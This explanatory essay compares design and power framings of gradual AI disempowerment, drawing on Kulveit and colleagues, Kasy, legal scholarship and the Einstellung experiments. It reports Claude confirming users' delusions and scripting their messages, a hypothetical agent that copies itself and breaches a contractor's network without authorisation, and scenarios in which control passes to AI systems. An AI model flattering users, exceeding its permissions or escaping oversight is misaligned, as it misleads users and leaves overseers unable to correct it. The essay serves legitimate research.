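# How engineers and social scientists frame AI disempowerment

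## What is gradual disempowerment, and what does it mean to frame a problem?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. The standard statement of the idea is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with people deliberately misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons, or with AI systems abruptly seizing power, perhaps after deceiving their makers. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a similar outcome could come about without anyone plotting it. In this scenario, firms, ministries and individuals each hand over a little more work because a machine does it better or more cheaply, and together those choices leave people unable to steer the institutions they live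 under.

Researchers who take this possibility seriously disagree about what kind of problem it is. Many who work on AI safety look for the fault in the design of systems. Many legal scholars and political economists look for it in who owns and controls them. (Political economy is the study of how power, property and institutions shape economic outcomes, and the reverse.)

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on alignment, the term AI researchers use for the degree to which a system does what people want. They apply it to whole societies as well as to AI models. In their sense, an economy is aligned to the extent that it supplies what people want. It need not be fair or just, and they explicitly set that question aside. They think present-day economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned, and ask what keeps them that way.

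Institutions serve people's interests partly because people act on them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people. A state that depends on its citizens to work, pay taxes and fight has reason to keep them healthy, educated and more or less cooperative, whether or not anyone demands it. Kulveit and colleagues call the first kind of influence explicit and the second implicit. They suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that people underrate it because no society has ever had to do without it.

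Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all do their part, mostly for their own gain. None of them has to care about the customer. She can influence them only because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody pays for her work. Much of the US economy depends on this loop of wages and spending. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues concede in a footnote that monopolies and other market failures complicate the picture, for coffee and for other goods.

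Now suppose AI does the customer's job better than she does. AI may also plan the harvest and route the ships, so the supply chain runs more smoothly than before. She still loses her wage, and with it the means to buy coffee, though nobody decided to deprive her of anything. Unless someone redistributes income to her, producers will sell to whoever still has money, and in the longer run that could mean automated firms buying energy and computing hardware from one another.

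The argument depends most on the claim that AI differs from earlier machines. Looms, washing machines and calculators took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave people no harder tasks to move to. A reader who thinks people will always keep some work worth paying for can reject the argument here. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer through investments or state benefits while directing a shrinking share of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to pay for necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

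The same argument applies to the state. Governments widened schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order. Taxes on AI profits, automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would make governments less dependent on their citizens. Elections might well continue, with politicians relying on AI systems for advice about laws that few citizens could understand.

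The nearest thing to real-world evidence for this is the rentier state, whose government lives largely off oil or similar income and depends less on its citizens' taxes, so it has less need to listen to them. This suggests a link between taxation and representation. But oil states still rely on human officials and police, so we can't tell from them what would happen if a government no longer needed people at all.

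Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas, customs and stories that compete to spread, much as organisms do. Until now these have all needed human hosts, and those that badly harmed their hosts tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited the damage. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could remove that limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now slip into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues regard the actual harm as small. The example is weak evidence that culture no longer depends on people, since human fascination with Sydney did much of the spreading.

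Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can undermine each other as easily as they can hold each other in check. States can regulate markets and public opinion can restrain states, but companies can also use their money to shape both policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same and win rules that allow more replacement, which would bring in more money to spend on influence. Weakness in one system therefore tends to spread to the others, and using a stronger system to support a weaker one can simply shift the burden. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may also pursue the reward more effectively than people did. By the end of this process, humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be permanent and could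 even lead to extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because people could be disempowered even if each system did exactly what its operator asked. Their argument is a chain of reasoning about incentives. Its figures show how much institutions depend on people today, but not how institutions would behave if that dependence ended.

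### Setting a problem and framing it

Readers may see different kinds of problem in the coffee story. One may see an economic system that someone ought to redesign before it stops responding to people. Another may ask who keeps the money that used to be paid as wages.

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön, a philosopher who studied how professionals think, distinguished solving a problem from setting one. Professionals seldom receive a problem ready-made. They meet a confused situation and have to decide what to attend to and what they are trying to achieve before any technique can help them. In his example, engineers know how to build a road, but deciding which road to build involves a confusing mix of geography, money and politics. If the finished road wrecks a neighbourhood, the engineers again face a situation that their methods do not define.

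Communication research describes more exactly what a problem consists of once somebody has set it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable. He argued that frames define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgement and suggest remedies, though a given text need not do all four. His example was American news coverage during the cold war, in which reporters presented certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral verdict, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

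Entman thought that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside this frame, so it got little coverage and few supporters.

He also cites the best-known experiment on framing, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safer option read "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. When the same option read "400 people will die", 22% chose it. Only the wording differed in that experiment, but the parties to the dispute over disempowerment also name different causes and would do different things.

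Problem framing means deciding what is wrong, what causes it, who can act and what would count as a solution. This list is adapted from Entman's, with "who can act" replacing moral judgement, because the people in this dispute mostly agree that losing human influence would be bad but disagree about who could prevent it.

Two framings recur. In the design framing, disempowerment comes from how people specify, build or connect systems, so the way to reduce it is to redesign them. In the power framing, it comes from who owns and controls AI, and reducing it means redistributing that control.

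### One social media feed under both framings

A social media feed is a convenient test case because researchers have described it in both ways. Platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, shares and likes a post will probably attract.

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alexandria* that ranking algorithms fail when they focus too narrowly on engagement. They built a browser extension that re-ranks a user's X feed according to any of 78 values, such as well-being or productive discourse. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that a feed optimised for engagement ends up favouring short-term, individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty. In their system, a language model labels each post with the values it expresses, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19. Users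 set each value's weight through a questionnaire or by moving controls, and the algorithm re-orders the feed to match.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the re-ranked version of their feed from the original, though less easily when they combined several values. The new order bore almost no relation to the old one, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

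In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy argues that such a feed is working as intended. An algorithm that promotes outrage to get ad clicks is doing its job, he writes, because outrage is good for advertising profits even when it is bad for society. He sees the problem as a conflict of interest, which arises because a few owners control what he calls the means of prediction: the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build AI. He expects little from well-meaning engineers, who work under the same pressure for profit as their employers, and more from unions, consumer advocates, journalists, judges and politicians. His solution is democratic control over AI's objectives. In a later brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), Kasy extends the argument to language models. He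 writes that owners' values enter most openly at the stage of training when developers reward answers that score well on the developers' own criteria.

The two sides are closer than Kasy sometimes suggests. He says computer scientists usually diagnose an "optimization error", a failure to maximise the given objective, but neither feed paper does. Both teams accept that the platforms maximise engagement and say that engagement is the wrong objective, which is close to Kasy's own complaint. The two sides still disagree about why the platforms have that objective and who would have to change it.

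Jahanbakhsh and colleagues discuss worries about the concentrated power of platforms, so theirs is not a pure case of the design framing. But they respond by giving users better controls, and they leave open how platforms, communities and users should divide authority. They also cite early evidence that pushing down posts with anti-democratic attitudes did not measurably reduce engagement, though one finding about one type of post can't show whether this holds for other kinds of content. If it does, platform owners would have little reason to resist a redesign. If it doesn't, somebody would have to make them accept one, and we would be back to Kasy's question about control.

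### The claim about training

From here on, "engineers" means people trained mostly in computer science, mathematics and related fields, including the many alignment researchers who are not engineers in the usual sense. "Social scientists" means economists, political scientists, sociologists and scholars in related fields, including legal scholars, who are prominent in this debate.

Differences in vocabulary are easy to find. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the gradual loss of control, along with five other risks, into a hazard, an event and a consequence, terms familiar from safety engineering. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the same worry by arguing that the returns from automation will go somewhere, that governments can redistribute them, and that humans will keep the vote.

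The claim to test is that engineers and social scientists frame AI disempowerment differently because of their training. Kasy comes close to asserting this when he writes that computer scientists "are trained to view most problems as optimization problems". Finding that the two groups write about it differently would not be enough to establish the claim, because people may have leaned towards one framing before they chose their field. The employers they work for and the colleagues they read after their training could also influence how they frame it.

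The claim must also be falsifiable, so the definitions above identify each framing by what its holders say about fault, cause, actor and solution, not by their academic degrees. Some cases are already awkward for it. Kasy came to economics with a background in mathematics and statistics, and he teaches the theory of machine learning to graduate students. Kulveit and colleagues apply the engineers' word "alignment" to entire civilisations, yet they trace the danger to economic and political incentives and call for help from economics, political science, sociology and anthropology.

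## How do alignment researchers, economists and lawyers describe the same loss of influence?

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to economies and states, treating them as an engineer would, as systems whose output some mechanism keeps near a target. For a chatbot that mechanism is training, and in an economy or a state it is the need for people. If the mechanism weakens, the output drifts from the target. Kulveit and colleagues therefore describe the task as aligning several interacting systems at once.

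The picture suits some institutions better than others. Kulveit and colleagues concede in a note that culture shapes people's wishes as well as serving them, so the target changes with the output. Their definition of alignment, which covers what humans want "individually or collectively", also doesn't address the fact that people want different things. An economy might satisfy nine people by sacrificing the tenth, and how well aligned it is would depend on how one weighs their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues can leave this open because the loss they fear would fall on humanity at large, but Kasy can't, because his criticism is aimed at a few owners.

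### Causes and remedies in the design framing

Kulveit and colleagues list causes that a political economist could also have listed. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions become less competitive than firms that don't. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must meet safety standards and pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but they have few such obligations for machines. Once a job looks likely to disappear, firms and students stop investing in the skills for it, so it disappears sooner. Governments feel similar pressure from rival states, and rulers may like AI officials that never take bribes or object to an order.

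Unlike much of political economy, they also want readers to consider that power may pass to the AI systems, because machine work could become too fast and complex for anybody to supervise. The existing debate, they write, often concentrates on the danger that a small group of people will gain power through AI.

Kulveit and colleagues sort their remedies into four kinds, beginning with measurement. Statisticians divide national income between labour and capital, and Kulveit and colleagues would add AI as a separate category. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, and how much popular culture people still produce. For states, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can still follow it. Few of these measures would come with a reference point, so a country might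 learn that AI systems make 30% of its major corporate decisions without knowing whether that is safe. Kulveit and colleagues list as open questions where the tipping points lie and how to tell a tool that helps people from one that displaces them.

Limits on AI influence are the most political of Kulveit and colleagues' proposals. Regulators could require human oversight of critical decisions, keep AI systems from acting alone in some fields, or restrict their ownership of assets. Governments could tax AI revenues progressively and spend the money on people's incomes and on keeping people at work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. Each one gives up some of the value that AI would have produced, which creates an incentive to evade it, and a country that restricts AI may end up weaker than one that doesn't. They also worry that redistribution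 could turn an economic problem into a political one, because people who live on state payments and pay little tax would depend on a government that no longer needs their money.

The third kind of remedy is to strengthen human influence. Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. They also favour better forecasting, for example through conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what would happen if a policy were adopted. They doubt that more direct democracy is always better, because it would be more exposed to any changes AI had already made to the culture.

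The last remedy is system-wide alignment, or "ecosystem alignment", which is more a research programme than a policy. Researchers would study how to preserve human values and agency in a civilisation of interacting people and machines, and Kulveit and colleagues hope to draw on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science. They admit that nobody has a compelling picture of the outcome to aim for, or a concrete and plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. The remedy closest to the design framing is therefore also the least developed, and governments could adopt taxes and rules sooner.

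### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues set out to measure this loss of influence in individual people rather than institutions. Two of the four authors had also worked on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The other two are at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot and published its own summary of the results.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might nudge her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife when she doesn't believe that. Or, short of time, she might ask it to draft her public comment and send a text that misstates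 her view.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make such distortions possible. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion, so Claude models were judging conversations with Claude. When the researchers compared these ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

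The table gives the results as shares of all conversations. The last column includes moderate cases as well as severe ones, so it can exceed the column before it.

| What may be distorted | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | about 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
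| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (closer to 9.5% in Anthropic's chart), but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which make up about 40% of use.

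In some of the conversations behind these figures, Claude told users who believed that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". Other users asked it to write all their texts to someone they were courting, and it gave them the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Some who sent such messages soon regretted it, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring phrase, but people who had come to believe something false mostly continued to believe it.

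Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. They could not determine the cause. New models came out at about that time, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, or may have become more willing to talk about personal troubles.

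Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. This matters because developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like. To test whether such a model favours disempowering answers, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited them, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting from a larger set did not much change how often the chosen answers were disempowering. The grader's labels were noisy, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

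Sharma and colleagues see a technical shortcoming: training relies too much on what users like in the moment. They want developers to reward long-term outcomes, build in occasional check-ins with the user, and publish benchmarks that let people compare assistants. Anthropic adds user education, on the grounds that people often ask for the very answers that undermine their judgement. These proposals all fall within the design framing, and none would change who decides what the company trains its models to do. A critic outside that framing could point out that flattery also serves the company's commercial interest in pleasing its users. The ratings are consistent with both the technical and the commercial explanation.

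The study also measures something narrower than gradual disempowerment. Under its definition, a woman who loses her job to AI, understands what has happened and acts on her own values is not situationally disempowered. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without situational disempowerment. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and chatbots outcompete people who work alone, and if the teams' output reflects the users' values less well. A growing share of the economy's work would then drift from what people care about. This is plausible, but one week of chatbot conversations can't show it.

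### From the objective to the owner

In his brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy starts with the textbook idea of AI that an engineer would use. He defines AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable objective. Such a system takes in data and chooses actions, and somebody specifies the number that measures how well it does.

His point that social media feeds can do harm while working as intended applies equally to hiring. An employer may use software to screen out job applicants who seem likely to join a union. The applicants will object even if the software works perfectly, because their interests conflict with the employer's and a more accurate system would hurt them more.

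Somebody has to settle whose interests the objective will serve, and in Kasy's account it is whoever controls the means of prediction. He explains why so few people control them by looking at what economists would call AI's production function, the relation between what goes in and how well the system performs. Researchers at Google DeepMind estimated one for language models in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

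*L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *N* is its number of adjustable parameters, and *D* is the amount of text it learns from. *A* and *B* are constants, and *E* is the error that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict language perfectly. Because the exponents are small, returns diminish steeply. A developer needs nearly eight times as many parameters to halve the part of the error that depends on model size, and about twelve times as much text to halve the part that depends on data. Companies concluded that they could buy a lead with enormous numbers of parameters and amounts of text, but could not get one through clever algorithms alone. Universities and other non-commercial groups stopped competing because they could not afford it.

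Kasy argues that customers have little power to discipline these companies by refusing to buy or withholding their data, as they do with firms in other industries, because machine learning is about patterns and one person's refusal hardly affects a pattern. Suppose a health insurer uses volunteers' records to learn to predict an illness from publicly available facts about people. A technique called differential privacy can hide whether any particular person's records were in the data, so each volunteer can safely share hers. But the insurer can still turn away everyone whose public details suggest the illness, including people who never shared anything. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Individual property rights over data do nothing to prevent it.

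Leaving a platform is also hard, because users go where their friends are. Kasy calls the big platforms "artificial natural monopolies". Phone companies let their customers call people on rival networks, and social networks could technically do the same. They deliberately don't, which makes it harder for users to leave, and they can then demand more data from people who feel unable to leave.

In his book, he compares gathering data to enclosing common land. Over decades, people put writing, pictures and conversation online, mostly unpaid, and companies have turned the collection into a private resource. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a fenced field, the originals are still open to anyone. It applies better to the livelihoods of illustrators and translators, who may lose work to systems trained on their output.

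Kasy concludes that if neither the market nor individual rights can settle a conflict over objectives, the people affected by the decisions must settle it together. He thinks a national vote every few years would be too blunt. He suggests assemblies chosen by lot, like juries, in which delegates of those affected would study a question and decide it. Another option is liquid democracy, where everyone may vote on each issue or lend their vote to somebody they trust. Participants would not need to understand neural networks to discuss whether an employer may screen for union sympathies.

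The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from inputs to objectives. Laws, customers and staff limit what owners can choose, and the argument works only if those limits are loose. It also depends on the AI system pursuing whatever objective its owner picks. Kasy's political conclusion concerns the chosen objective, which is what the system's owner or operator wants it to achieve. Most alignment research concerns the gap between that and the pursued objective, which is what the system's behaviour tends to achieve.

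### Whose welfare counts

Economists have a standard way of writing down the conflict that Kasy describes. Let *a* stand for one way of setting up an AI system, and let *u<sub>i</sub>(a)* be how well off person *i* is as a result. Social welfare is then a weighted sum:

$$W(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i\, u_i(a)$$

The weight *ω<sub>i</sub>* is how much person *i* counts. For example, a social media feed can promote either outrage or calmer posts, and for simplicity only its owner and a typical user matter. Outrage is worth 10 to the owner and 2 to the user, while calm is worth 6 to the owner and 7 to the user. If each has a weight of one half, calm wins by 6.5 to 6. Once the owner's weight exceeds five ninths, outrage wins.

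The technology is the same in both answers. An engineer can improve the calculation by measuring *u* more accurately or by searching harder for the best *a*. Experiments can show how each setting affects each person, but not how much each person ought to count. Kasy objects that those who control the means of prediction set the weights in their own favour. A firm that maximises profit, for example, behaves as though all the weight lay on its shareholders.

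The same notation can express what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Even a wholly selfish owner has reason to care about other people as long as profits depend on healthy workers and solvent customers. Their welfare then enters the owner's *u*, whatever weight they have in the sum. If AI replaces both workers and customers, people with no weight in the sum lose that protection and have no other. Redistributing control would then matter more than it does now, which Kasy could take as support.

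But a weighted sum shows who benefits without showing who decides. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their influence shrinks. A benevolent machine government might produce a very high *W*, with equal weights for everybody, and still leave people unable to change its policies. Kasy wants affected people to choose the weights, so he would object to such a government too. The formula can't represent that objection, though, and a reader who cares only about welfare may not share it.

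### How law and politics create private control

Other economists had emphasised power before Kasy did. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that societies choose the direction of technology and that workers share in the gains only when they have the power to insist on it. In their account, machines in early industrial Britain raised output for decades before most workers' wages rose much. They want inventors and firms to favour technology that gives workers new tasks over technology that merely replaces them. Kasy makes the same distinction for AI in the workplace.

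Acemoglu and Johnson treat the replacement of workers as a path that powerful people have chosen and that others can oppose, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force it on nearly everybody, including firms that would rather keep their staff. A government could partly test these views by taxing automation and subsidising tools for workers. The result would favour Acemoglu and Johnson if firms adapted and prospered, and Kulveit and colleagues if firms lost out to foreign rivals that had automated fully.

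Legal scholars have studied how companies came to hold data and computing power, a question Kasy says little about. Katharina Pistor's *The Code of Capital* (2019) describes how lawyers use property, contract and company law, which the state enforces, to turn assets such as land, debts and ideas into lasting private wealth. Julie Cohen's *Between Truth and Power* (2019) takes a similar approach to the digital economy, where companies treat personal data as raw material that is free to take. Amy Kapczynski's essay *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020) shows how firms keep control of data through trade secrecy and contracts even where nobody strictly owns it.

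If a company's control over data rests on trade secrecy law, a legislature can weaken that control by amending the law, without nationalising anything or waiting for a citizens' assembly. Judges and legislators also share responsibility, because they helped create the arrangement that Kasy wants to undo.

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from the problem of identifying AIs rather than from ownership. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to speed up her home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and recruits agents from other companies. Months later the FBI arrives because her home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits authorising the connection. A court could not determine which AI was responsible, or even how many there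 were.

They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every action on its behalf would need a secure digital certificate, which would let a court trace the action to a human owner. A public registry could list what each agent may do, such as spending up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. More ambitiously, the A-corp's property is meant to give the AI systems themselves a reason to obey the law. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the systems managing an A-corp would be careful about whom they trusted with its funds and would try not to lose them in damages. A-corps with careless managers would go bankrupt. Registration must eventually become compulsory by law, they think, because many people who meet an AI agent, such as a pedestrian hit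 by a driverless car, never chose to deal with it.

The authors mostly treat this as a design problem, specifying certificates, permissions and incentives much as an engineer would. They assume that AI systems often pursue goals that neither their makers nor their users chose. Kasy's argument does not allow for such systems. However, they answer the worry about gradual disempowerment with redistribution, the political answer mentioned earlier, and add that a government could tax an A-corp's assets. They think that without A-corps, the gains may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology.

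Kulveit and colleagues would hesitate at both steps. A-corps would deliberately let AI systems control assets, even if people held the shares, whereas Kulveit and colleagues list restricting AI ownership of assets among their remedies. They also doubt that a state that no longer needs its citizens would keep redistributing to them. Both texts combine design with politics, but they give nearly opposite advice about AI and property because they differ in their confidence in existing institutions. *How to Count AIs* depends on courts, tax authorities and voters remaining effective, while Kulveit and colleagues expect them to weaken.

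### How far the contrast holds

The study of Claude conversations and Kasy's brief are the purest examples of the two framings, but even they share some vocabulary. Kasy sets out AI's production function in equations and wants to align AI's objectives "with those of society at large". Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxation, regulation and international agreements. They agree with Kasy that obedient AI systems would not be enough, but he worries about whom the systems would obey, while they worry that institutions would stop needing people.

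Kasy's description of his opponents doesn't fit Kulveit and colleagues well. He writes that both AI's enthusiasts and its "doomers" regard its arrival as inevitable and see the main conflict as one between humans and machines. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, and their argument doesn't depend on a hostile machine or a sudden leap past human intelligence.

The accounts still disagree about whether owners would keep control. Kasy fears rule by AI systems that serve a small oligarchy, which would stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think the oligarchs might lose control as well. They cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital does not secure power in times of fast growth, since England's landowners were dominant when the industrial revolution began but lost out to entrepreneurs. The parallel is loose because the entrepreneurs were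 people, not AI systems. The two predictions lead to different advice. Putting the public in the owners' place would solve most of the problem if owners remain in control, but if they are losing control too, the public would take over institutions it could not steer and would face the same pressure to hand over decisions.

The table sets out both framings in their typical form, with the main exceptions in the last row.

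| | Design framing | Power framing |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Economies, states, cultures or chatbots drift from what people want | AI serves its owners' interests at other people's expense |
| What causes it | Weakened feedback, poor training signals, and competition that rewards replacing people | Concentrated control of data, computing power, expertise and energy, which law helps to protect |
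| Who can act | Researchers, developers, regulators, and states acting together | Workers, consumers, citizens, courts and legislatures |
| What would count as a solution | Systems that go on responding to people when they no longer need them | Affected people choose AI's objectives and share in the gains |
| Main exceptions | Kulveit and colleagues trace the danger to economic and political incentives and propose taxes | *How to Count AIs* relies on redistribution but puts most of its effort into technical and legal design |

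## Do people see the problems that their tools can solve?

Kasy remarks that computer scientists learn to view most problems as optimisation problems. This is a version of an old complaint about specialists, best known as the saying that to a man with a hammer, everything looks like a nail. If that is true of researchers in general, it could help explain why engineers and social scientists frame AI disempowerment differently. But the saying contains more than one claim, and experiments support some much better than others.

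### From Kaplan's hammer to Maslow's

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan named this idea the law of the instrument in February 1962, in a banquet speech to the American Educational Research Association. He urged scientists to choose their methods with judgement, because a method that is handy, or that they are well trained in, may still not suit the problem. A boy who gets a hammer, he said, finds that everything needs pounding. In 1868 a London magazine, *Once a Week*, had already joked about a boy hacking at the doorposts with a hammer and chisel.

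In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), his book on the methods of the behavioural sciences, Kaplan wrote that a scientist "formulates problems in a way which requires for their solution" the techniques he has mastered. This goes further than the story about the boy, who only uses the wrong tool, because the scientist changes the question to fit his tool. Kaplan also described a drunkard who dropped his door key elsewhere but looks for it under a street lamp because the light is better there.

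Kaplan borrowed a second phrase, "trained incapacity", which writers usually credit to the economist Thorstein Veblen. In 1914 Veblen applied it to businessmen, who he thought had focused on profit for so long that they could no longer judge production. The literary theorist Kenneth Burke later illustrated it with chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings, and so also come when the bell is rung to round them up for punishment. Their training worked well until the situation changed. Kaplan's own example was that adults pick up a foreign accent less easily than children do because they already speak their own language so well. On this view, a specialist's blind spot is a side effect of the skill itself and needn't come from laziness or self-interest.

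The popular wording comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow. In *The Psychology of Science* (1966), he recalled an automatic car wash that did a beautiful job on cars but treated anything else that entered it as a car. He supposed that people are tempted to treat everything as a nail if a hammer is the only tool they have. The word "only" makes this a weaker claim than Kaplan's, because someone with a single tool has little choice, while Kaplan's scientist could learn another technique or ask a colleague.

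The hammer image runs together three claims:

- Experts choose familiar methods even when better ones are available.
- Experts formulate problems so that their methods will apply.
- Experts fail to notice what their methods cannot handle.

A researcher could do any of these without the others. Sharma and colleagues, for example, defined disempowerment as something they could look for in chatbot transcripts, which fits Kaplan's description of formulating a problem to suit a technique. But they also acknowledged the limits of that definition, so they had noticed what it left out. A conversation with a political economist might be enough to settle much of the dispute if engineers only formulate the problem differently, but it won't be enough if they can't see the problem she describes.

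None of the experiments relevant to these claims is about AI. Their tasks involved pouring water, playing chess, reading about a steel company and working out how to improve Soviet farming.

### Choosing the familiar method

In a classic 1942 experiment, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jugs. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, one can get 100 units by filling the largest jug, pouring off 21 and then pouring off 3 twice. After five practice problems that this method solved, Luchins set problems that also had a shortcut. One can get 20 units from jugs of 23, 49 and 3 either by the old method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) or by filling the first jug and pouring off 3. More than 80% of people used the old method. He then gave them a problem that only the shortcut could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of a group that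 had skipped the practice problems. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

Luchins's participants had practised for only a few minutes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, looked for the effect among strong chess players, recruited from clubs in Oxford, Tuzla and Sarajevo and at a Bosnian team championship. They showed each player a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. The position could be won in five moves with a "smothered mate", a trick that young players learn early, or in three moves with a less familiar solution. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

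The table shows the share of players who found the three-move win. Because chess ratings measure playing strength precisely, the table also shows how many standard deviations each group was above the average rated player.

| Players | Strength above average | Familiar win also available | Familiar win removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
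| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

All the experts found the shorter win when the familiar one was unavailable, so they were capable of finding it. When the familiar win was available, they did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them in a game. The groups were small (the 18% of Masters was two people), but the effect reappeared in a second experiment, in which different players were asked simply to find the best move in more ordinary positions.

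Experts also badly underestimated how often players miss the better solution. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other strong players and asked what share of people at each level would find the better one. They guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, but none did.

The Grandmasters, who were stronger still, all found the shorter win. They too noticed the smothered mate first, then searched for a median of only seven more seconds, no longer than the players who failed. Greater expertise made players less rigid in this experiment. That fits poorly with the idea of trained incapacity, which usually holds that knowledge hardens into habit.

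The familiar method also has to work reasonably well to hold people back, because they look for another when it plainly fails. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave players positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

Unlike the two sides in the dispute over disempowerment, chess players agree on what winning is. The experiment also provides no evidence about disciplines, since the players had learned both the familiar win and the better one in the same game.

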